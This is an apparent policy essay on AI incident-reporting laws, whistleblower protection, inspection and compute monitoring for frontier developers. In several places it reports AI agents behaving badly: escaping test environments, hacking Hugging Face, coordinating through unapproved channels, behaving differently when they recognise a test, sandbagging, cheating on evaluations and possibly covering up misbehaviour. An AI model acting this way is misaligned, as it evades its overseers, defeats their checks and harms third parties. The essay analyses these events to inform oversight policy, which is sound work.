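The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. A developer must report theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy) or tampering with them only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The same condition applies to loss of control of a model. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

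Under this definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt, however dangerous the model.

New York's definition is almost identical, according to a legal summary on Mondaq (2026). Illinois also counts only certain kinds of unauthorised access to model weights, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets deadlines that depend on the harm, where the Act says only "without undue delay".

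| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm; also dangerous deception of the developer | Nearly the same | Similar | Serious harm; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
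| Imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | AI Office |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may share reports within government | Exempt from public-records requests; DIGIT may share reports with the attorney general | Confidential reporting channels | Officials have a duty of confidentiality |

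The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so, whichever comes first. A developer therefore can't delay the New York deadline by putting off its formal conclusion.

A California report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. New York's office can write rules that require more information after an incident. Developers that follow the EU code send an initial report, regular updates while the problem continues, and a final report after they resolve it.

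California's law also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent federal reporting scheme in place of its own. Reports made under the federal scheme wouldn't have to go to California, so the state could learn less about incidents than it does now.

Members of the public can report incidents through the same state portal as developers, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Hugging Face could have used it in July. But the statute requires officials to review developers' reports and only allows them to review the public's.

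### Whether the July 2026 incidents would have counted

Nobody died or was injured in July, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Hugging Face said the only customer content OpenAI's agents reached was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The incident could therefore fall only under California's deception clause.

OpenAI's agents bypassed technical controls and worked together through unapproved channels. A prosecutor could call this deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI could reply that escaping a test environment isn't the same as deceiving the people who run it. The exception for tests would give the company only limited help, because the test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. The prosecutor would also have to show that the behaviour increased the risk of catastrophe, which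 seems plausible when hundreds of agents break into another company's systems.

Anthropic's incidents almost certainly fall outside the clause, because its models used a connection that was already open and had no controls to subvert.

State officials don't seem to think the law clearly covers cases like these. In September Newsom asked them how to extend it to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the hackings, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

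New York's and Illinois's laws use similar definitions, so they would probably have led to the same results had they been in force. The EU code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, fits the facts much better because it names cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that a developer must report within five days. But the EU's duties apply to models that a company has placed on the European market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model. OpenAI could therefore argue that it didn't have to report anything to the AI Office. Anthropic would find that harder to argue for any Claude model it had already released.

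OpenAI's staff connected their alarm to Hugging Face on 20 July. If that counts as the date of discovery, and if all four regimes had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due in New York and Illinois on 23 July, in Brussels on 25 July and in California on 4 August. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. The date of discovery is open to argument. OpenAI's account begins with an alarm from its monitoring, while the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) says the company claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

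Either company may have filed a confidential report anyway. Because reports are exempt from public-records requests, outsiders can't easily find out.

### The alleged gap between 27 and more than 80

California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time the state sued, but had told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested these allegations. IBTimes UK points out that the larger figure doesn't mean OpenAI's agents carried out 80 successful attacks.

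According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

Even if the numbers are right, they don't show that OpenAI broke a reporting law. If none of the incidents met California's definition, the company had no duty under SB 53 to report them. The complaint's title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The attorney general learned of the larger figure through an investigation that began after a victim made one attack public.

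### Shorter deadlines and near misses

In November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended cutting the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reported. It also recommended covering more kinds of incident, including loss of control like that in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "full incident reporting".

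The wider trigger matters more than the shorter deadline. A 48-hour rule would make no difference if the law didn't cover the incident. A rule that covered any unauthorised escape from a test environment would have applied to OpenAI's agent in late May, weeks before the break-in. Safety engineers call such an event a near miss, because it could have caused serious harm but didn't.

In a more recent example from California's complaint, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run on 20 September and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Existing law would probably not require OpenAI to report this, although a regulator would want to know why nothing stopped the run automatically.

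A very broad rule could send officials more trivial reports than they can handle. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others treats how to sort the information as one of the main choices California has to make in applying its law. The numbers so far look manageable, though. Anthropic's July review found only six serious cases, and a small team could read 80 reports from one company. A clear factual trigger, such as a model accessing a system without permission, would also leave less room for argument than "materially increased catastrophic risk".

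Shorter deadlines make the first report less reliable. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first which model had attacked it. A brief early notice followed by a compulsory fuller report would suit such incidents better than a single deadline. California's proposal would be weaker if it kept the second report optional.

### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

Pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes in large numbers. The American system for collecting these reports grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

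The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

A pilot sends NASA a form with a strip at the top for a name and contact details. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may call the pilot with questions. NASA then sends the strip back to the pilot, date-stamped as proof that the pilot filed the report, and removes anything else that could identify those involved before the report enters a public database. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it.

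The FAA promises not to use these reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days. For the waiver to apply, the violation must also have been inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

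Many airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which employees' reports go to a committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA. If the committee accepts a report, the employee may have to take extra training, but the FAA doesn't penalize them. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification.

The regulator takes part in these action programmes, so reporters are somewhat less separated from it but the problems they report get fixed sooner.

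#### Evidence that the reports improve safety

Denmark offers the clearest evidence that removing penalties increases reporting. Danish air traffic controllers could be prosecuted for letting two aircraft come too close, and they seldom reported their mistakes. A 2001 law promised confidentiality, and immunity for most events reported within 72 hours. The Danish air traffic control service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004).

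Denmark kept some penalties, however. Controllers who reported a mistake had immunity, but failing to report one was an offence. The immunity did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to drugs or alcohol.

It is much harder to show that these reports prevent crashes. Flying on American airlines became far safer as the programmes grew, but airlines were also installing better collision and terrain warnings and changing how they trained their crews. Nobody has run an experiment in which some airlines had confidential reporting and others didn't. NASA warns that its database can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. In 2009 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was making poor use of the airline programmes, partly because it did not get enough detail from them to spot national trends.

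The best evidence comes from individual cases in which reports led someone to fix a confusing chart or procedure. These cases are decent evidence that the reporting systems find hazards, but they give little indication of how many lives the systems save.

#### When an airline discloses its own violations

Under a separate FAA programme for companies, an airline can avoid a fine if it discloses a violation before the FAA finds it, stops it at once and fixes the cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft on nearly 60,000 flights without compulsory checks for fuselage cracks. It then flew them on another 1,451 flights before finishing the checks, which found cracks in six of the aircraft.

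An FAA supervisor who was too friendly with Southwest had accepted the disclosure without making sure that the aircraft stayed on the ground, so the programme in effect gave the airline amnesty for a violation that was still going on. This came to light only because two FAA inspectors blew the whistle. Congress held hearings in 2008, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

### The price of a confession

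Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large a discount a regulator can offer without weakening deterrence. A company that has already broken a rule will confess if the reduced penalty, r, is smaller than the penalty it expects if it keeps quiet, which is p × F, the chance of being caught multiplied by the full fine. To discourage the breach in the first place, r must also be larger than the gain, G. The regulator therefore needs

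G < r < p × F.

In the earlier example, a developer saves $200 million by skipping a safeguard and has a 20% chance of a $1.5 billion fine, so its expected penalty is $300 million. If the regulator reduces the fine to $250 million for companies that confess, the developer has no reason to skip the safeguard, but would have a reason to confess if it had skipped it. With only a 5% chance of being caught, the expected penalty falls to $75 million. No discount can then both attract confessions and deter violations, because the reduced fine would have to be below $75 million to do the first and above $200 million to do the second. The regulator would first have to get better at catching companies that don't confess.

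The calculation applies to deliberate breaches. An honest accident brings the company no gain for a penalty to cancel, so the regulator can be more lenient. But a company that always expects leniency may take less care.

#### The EPA's audit policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered such discounts since 1995. A company that finds a violation must normally disclose it within 21 days and correct it within 60. It must have found the problem voluntarily and before a regulator or outsider would have, and it must cooperate with the agency and take steps to prevent a repeat. Repeat violations don't qualify, and neither do those that cause serious actual harm or may present an imminent and substantial danger.

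A company that meets every condition doesn't pay the part of the fine based on how serious the violation was. If it meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, the EPA cuts that part by 75%. The agency can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rule. In the example, this would cost the developer $200 million, so confessing wouldn't leave it with a profit.

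Companies may use the policy mainly to disclose minor violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed with those that the EPA found itself. The disclosed ones tended to be minor and often concerned paperwork. These disclosures still have some value, since missing paperwork can hide larger problems, but a regulator shouldn't take a large number of them as proof that it is hearing about the worst breaches.

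Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which facilities use the policy and whether they improve. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement action, such as an inspection, or if state law offered immunity. Companies therefore seem to respond to both the threat of enforcement and the prospect of lighter penalties.

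Their *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities which disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these facilities less afterwards, and the improvement suggests that this trust was reasonable. But companies choose whether to disclose, so even careful matching can't completely rule out that the ones that came forward were already planning to improve.

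Another of their studies, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), looked at facilities that had promised to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor records were less likely to follow through. These findings support frequent inspections with few threats, but they don't support relying on self-disclosure to reform the worst companies, which would include a developer that hides its incidents.

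### Whistleblowers

When a company keeps quiet about a problem, its employees may be the only other people who know about it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the companies' auditors (10%) or the federal securities regulator (7%). Most of the employees who were identified said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

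#### California

SB 53 bans developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but the statute doesn't list journalists.

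If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can quickly order a temporary remedy, which stays in force during an appeal. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and show the reports to directors and officers every quarter. A director or officer accused of wrongdoing in a report isn't shown that report.

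These are strong protections, but few people have them. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds test environments might see an agent escape and not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a violation, but as the July incidents show, an alarming event may not be a violation. An engineer who isn't covered could therefore have no clear protection for reporting a danger that broke no law.

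Contractors and former employees are also left out. An earlier draft of the bill covered contractors, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), but the legislature removed them. The November recommendations would add both groups. This matters because people often speak up only after they have left, and because developers use outside specialists for much of their safety testing.

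Illinois likewise protects covered employees and requires large developers to offer anonymous internal reporting, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower statute covers former employees and independent contractors, and it protects reports of serious public dangers as well as violations. Contractors may therefore be better protected on paper in New York than in California.

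California's complaint accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, an allegation the state still has to prove. The Los Angeles Times reported that the attorney general has also publicly asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

#### The EU

The AI Office runs an anonymous inbox for engineers, contractors, compliance staff and others with a professional connection to a developer. They can write in any EU language, track their report and answer questions without giving their names (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors, job applicants and former workers.

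The directive will probably protect the best-informed employees less. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and an engineer there can write to the AI Office but can't easily use a European law to win back a job with an American employer. The anonymous inbox helps somewhat, but a company may be able to guess who wrote a report if few people knew about the incident.

Some victims have no dedicated channel for complaining to the AI Office. Its ordinary complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties of developers of general-purpose models. A separate channel does, but only from companies that have built an AI system on the model in question, and they have to give their names. A company that a model has attacked can't use any of the three channels if it has no professional connection with the developer. It could still write an ordinary letter, but California's public portal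 is clearly better for victims.

### What would work with a handful of rivals

Anonymous reporting works for pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them. There are so few frontier AI developers that if a report describes an escape by 700 agents during a hacking test, everybody in the industry will know whose agents they were. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. The office will have to choose between a summary too vague to learn from and one that identifies the company.

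Naming the company may be less harmful than it seems. OpenAI's public announcement in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which a confidential report to the state would not have done. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't provide for warning other developers. One company could learn about a hazard, as United's pilots did in 1974, while its rivals kept running into it. The state could send other developers a short technical warning within days and leave the full account, including who was to blame, until later.

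The separation between the people who collect reports and the people who punish would be easier to copy. California and New York both send reports to an office outside the attorney general's, but officials can pass the reports on, and neither state's law limits their use in a lawsuit. A rule like the FAA's would stop prosecutors from using a promptly filed report as evidence but let them prove the case from other sources. The rule would have to cover the company as well as its staff, because the penalty usually falls on the developer, whereas in aviation it can fall on the individual pilot.

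The biggest difference between frontier AI and aviation is how much harm a single incident could do. Pilots make many small errors for every crash, so the industry can learn from errors long before anyone dies. All of the schemes above also refuse immunity for accidents or serious harm. California's present law requires reports mainly after such harm has happened, when it is too late for the lessons to prevent it, and offers no protection to a developer that reports something smaller. A better rule would require developers to report near misses. It would waive penalties for honest mistakes that they report and fix promptly, and keep the heaviest penalties for concealment.

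Near-miss reports can't replace the power to stop a dangerous test while it is running, since the next incident might be a catastrophe. They can't replace investigation either. The 53 or more alleged incidents that OpenAI hadn't made public became known because the attorney general demanded answers, months after some of them would have been most useful to know about.

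## Inspection, model access and monitoring of computing power

Inspectors can look for problems without waiting for a developer to disclose them. An inspector with the right and a reason to read OpenAI's and Anthropic's records could have found signs of trouble at both companies well before July.

How much an inspector has to see depends on the rule. An inspector needs little more than the model itself to check whether it refuses to help make a weapon, but has to go inside a company to check how it uses an unreleased model.

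| Subject of the rule | What an inspector has to see | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Its answers to the inspector's own questions, with safeguards on and off | Queries, including to a version without safeguards |
| Hidden abilities or tendencies | Its full written reasoning and internal activity, and how it responds to further training | Access to the model's internals |
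| Training and testing | Data, logs, intermediate versions and all test results, including bad ones | Company records |
| Internal use | Logs of what agents did, a list of unreleased models, interviews with staff | On-site |
| Security | Who can copy the model, and how the defences hold up against a staged attack | On-site |
| Computing power | Numbers of chips, how long they ran and for whom | Records of the developer and the data centre |

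With query-only access, the inspector sends the model prompts and reads the answers, much as a customer would. This can prove a violation, because one usable recipe for a pathogen disproves a claim that the model never gives them, but it can't prove compliance. If the model refuses all of 1,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests, the inspector can be 95% confident only that the model's failure rate on such requests is below about 0.3%. At a million such requests a day, that would still allow about 3,000 failures daily. Queries also can't show whether the developer ran the tests it promised.

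With deeper access, an inspector can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which companies often hide from customers. The inspector can also measure the activity inside the model's network and train the model further to see what it can do. These methods might reveal an ability that ordinary questions don't bring out. But a model contains no reliable record of what the company has used it for, so even complete access to it won't expose an unreported incident.

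Inspectors have to visit a company to test its internal systems. METR sent a staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems it uses to monitor its own agents, and later in 2026 an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities in the companies' defences, which customers could not have found because they never interact with these systems. METR also warned in October that AI systems could start to cover up their misbehaviour, so an inspector who relies on logs needs to check that the agents can't edit them.

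### A government test of OpenAI's models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) showed in December 2026 how much a state tester can learn from a model without investigating the company that developed it. Its staff spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences.

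Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the task, in which each model started on a networked computer without login details. It had to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled copy of an administrator's password. AISI gave it the goal but no hints, and had not planted a way in.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In April, AISI used a much easier network, The Last Ones, and the best model completed the whole attack in only three of ten attempts.

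A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be connecting from inside the network, which made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. Nobody was defending the network, some of Windows's protections were off, and the software lacked recent security updates. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI, however, calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' performance.

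Such a test is useful to a regulator mainly because the developer didn't write it. OpenAI couldn't have trained its models on a private network that AISI had never used before, so a regulator can use the test to independently check the company's claims about their hacking abilities. But AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, which requires access that ordinary customers don't have, and AISI has no power to demand that access. A regulator also can't learn from the results how OpenAI guards the models or uses them internally.

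A test like this also quickly becomes too easy. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, although Britain's AI minister had not expected any model to do so until 2027.

### Why a model may behave differently under test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American regulators learned of the problem after university researchers measured the cars' emissions while driving them, and the company admitted the deception in 2015.

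An AI model can do something similar even if nobody programs it to cheat. Tests often have recognisable features, such as invented company names or improbably neat files, and models' training data includes a great deal about AI testing. If training rewards good behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests, a model may learn to behave well mainly in those situations. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that models were less likely to take covert actions when they recognised that they were being tested.

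Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with an agent in a closed-off environment on AISI's research platform. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was testing it, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

A model might also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2025 AISI study, one team trained some models to underperform, and another team could not reliably identify them. Querying the models failed when the sandbagging ones convincingly imitated weaker models. Examining their internal activity was more promising but could still be evaded. Further training on a correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model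 had been sandbagging. An inspector who could only query the models would have had the least chance of finding the hidden abilities.

Cheating causes the opposite error, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer can score above its real ability. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to review what the model did as well as count its successes.

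METR tried this when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), it used AI to review the model's reasoning, caught many cases of cheating, and concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. The answers made METR more confident, but they came from the model's developer. A regulator could go further by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary work, much as the researchers compared Volkswagen's cars in the laboratory and on the road.

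### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Nobody could answer this question by testing a public model. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, so the answer affects whether the company has to follow its own stricter rules.

METR asked Anthropic for data on almost every part of the process. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the list, which includes test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, the computing power used for training, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Using an index that combines many tests into one score, METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval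 1.5 to 2.8).

Taking the other evidence into account, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but considers that figure very uncertain. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight, because the answers came from informal polls that people hadn't thought much about, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

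Access to unreleased models made a clear difference to estimates of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported that Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October, and they accounted for much of the acceleration. An earlier Anthropic estimate that excluded the newest models put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

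METR could also check Anthropic's public statements. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. In November, METR compared Anthropic's August report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A regulator enforcing a rule against misleading risk statements would want to know about this, though it doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

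Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could disclose only that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

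That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but not against showing them to a regulator. The limits on what METR itself could see are more worrying for enforcement. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information and kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's earlier pilot assessment of several companies allowed any of them to drop out without the public knowing.

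### Inspectors who work on site

Anthropic has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Nuclear plants and banks have had inspectors on site for decades, but those inspectors work for the government and the companies can't remove them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and extended the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It has normally kept at least two at each site and moved them on after at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. The operator must give them an office and the same freedom of movement as its regular employees, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Resident inspectors watch work in the control room, attend meetings and read the plant's own log of faults. They report what they find to the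 NRC, which can order repairs, impose fines or shut the reactor down, but the inspectors themselves don't run the plant or punish anyone.

Inspectors can miss a problem even when they are on site every day. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The leak had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The NRC's own review concluded that the agency had failed to put together information it already had.

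Federal supervisors keep teams of examiners at the largest American banks. These examiners can look at any of a bank's books and question its officers under oath. JPMorgan Chase had dozens of examiners when its London traders lost about $6 billion in 2012. A Senate investigation found that the bank had kept important information from its main supervisor, but also that the supervisor had not followed up when expected reports failed to arrive and traders repeatedly broke their risk limits.

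Examiners can also become too deferential. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis found that its staff were reluctant to challenge the banks they supervised. Still, close supervision does seem to help. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with banks of a similar size in districts with bigger rivals. The more closely supervised banks took fewer risks and had steadier earnings, without growing more slowly or making less profit.

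A resident inspector at OpenAI might have heard about the warnings that its managers missed before the July break-in, but might not have understood them any better. The Davis-Besse and JPMorgan cases suggest that an inspector needs someone at the regulator's headquarters who reads the reports and asks why any are missing.

### An experiment with random inspections

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) measures the effect of inspections without the usual bias towards the worst companies, because California's workplace safety agency had chosen some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. It compares 409 workplaces randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. It counts injuries from insurance claims, since an inspection might change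 how carefully a company fills in its own injury log.

Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales or drove companies out of business. They valued the avoided injuries at roughly $355,000 per inspection.

This is some of the strongest evidence that inspection works, but it isn't evidence that inspection works without punishment. The California inspectors could issue citations and fines, and the experiment did not include a group that received only advice. The improvement may have come partly from learning about hazards and partly from fear of a penalty.

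There are so few frontier developers that a regulator can't learn much by inspecting a random half of them. It could instead choose at random which days, test runs or teams to examine within each company, so that nobody can predict what it will check. Finding rare events, though, takes an automated search of every log, because a random sample will probably miss them. Anthropic found six serious cases in 141,006 test runs. An inspector who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

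### Monitoring computing power

An inspector also has to know which companies to visit. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so governments are more likely to spot the training than a dangerous line of code.

The legal thresholds count the operations in a training run, C, which a developer can calculate from the number of chips (N), the top speed of each (s), the share of that speed it achieves in practice (u) and the running time (t):

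C = N × s × u × t.

A common Nvidia chip, the H100, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If 30,000 of them run at 40% of their top speed, they do 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach the American threshold of 10^26 after about 96 days. An outsider can count the chips and the days, but the 40% figure is harder to check. A developer that falsely claimed 30% would report 7.5 × 10^25 operations for the same run and stay under the threshold.

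*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government could build a monitoring system on this basis. Developers would initially notify the government before starting a large training run. Later, they might have to submit a risk assessment or wait for approval before starting. The EU already requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. A 2023 US executive order also required reports on very large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

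Data centres would provide a second source of information. If a cloud company reported that one customer had used 30,000 chips for three months, and that customer had declared no training run, officials could ask the customer what the chips were used for. This check is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because both reports then come from the same company. Electricity records could help, since 30,000 such chips and their cooling draw about 40 megawatts.

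Officials would also need to know where the chips are. Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip a unique identity, recording each sale in a registry, and sending auditors to check that randomly chosen chips are where the registry puts them. Sampling works well here. If a share f of a company's chips is missing, an auditor who checks n of them at random will find at least one missing with probability

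1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a tenth of the chips in a data centre are missing, an auditor who checks 44 has a 99% chance of discovering that some are gone, even if the centre has 100,000 chips. If only 1% are missing, the auditor has to check about 460 for the same chance.

An auditor could check whether chips are busy by sending a cryptographic puzzle to a random sample of them. A chip that does not return a solution in time may be working on an undeclared training run. The auditor learns that the chip is in use but not what it is calculating, so the company's methods stay private.

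Belfield would make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on taking part in this system. That would let a government enforce the rules without fines, although a frontier developer would probably much rather pay a fine than lose its chips.

#### What computing power no longer reveals

In 2024, Belfield assumed that better models would keep needing more computing power, and acknowledged that the case for monitoring would be much weaker if training became far more efficient or easier to spread over several sites. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that year that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, well below the American threshold and only slightly above the European one. A regulator could lower the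 threshold every year, but the lower threshold would also cover many ordinary models.

In its recent work at Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration, so officials who watched only the size of training runs would have missed it.

Distributed training is a more manageable problem. If a developer splits a run of 10^26 operations equally among four data centres, each does only 2.5 × 10^25. The total still counts under the law, but officials would miss the run if a reporting rule applied to each site separately. They would have to add up the reports by customer, and even then a developer could hide the run by renting chips through several companies.

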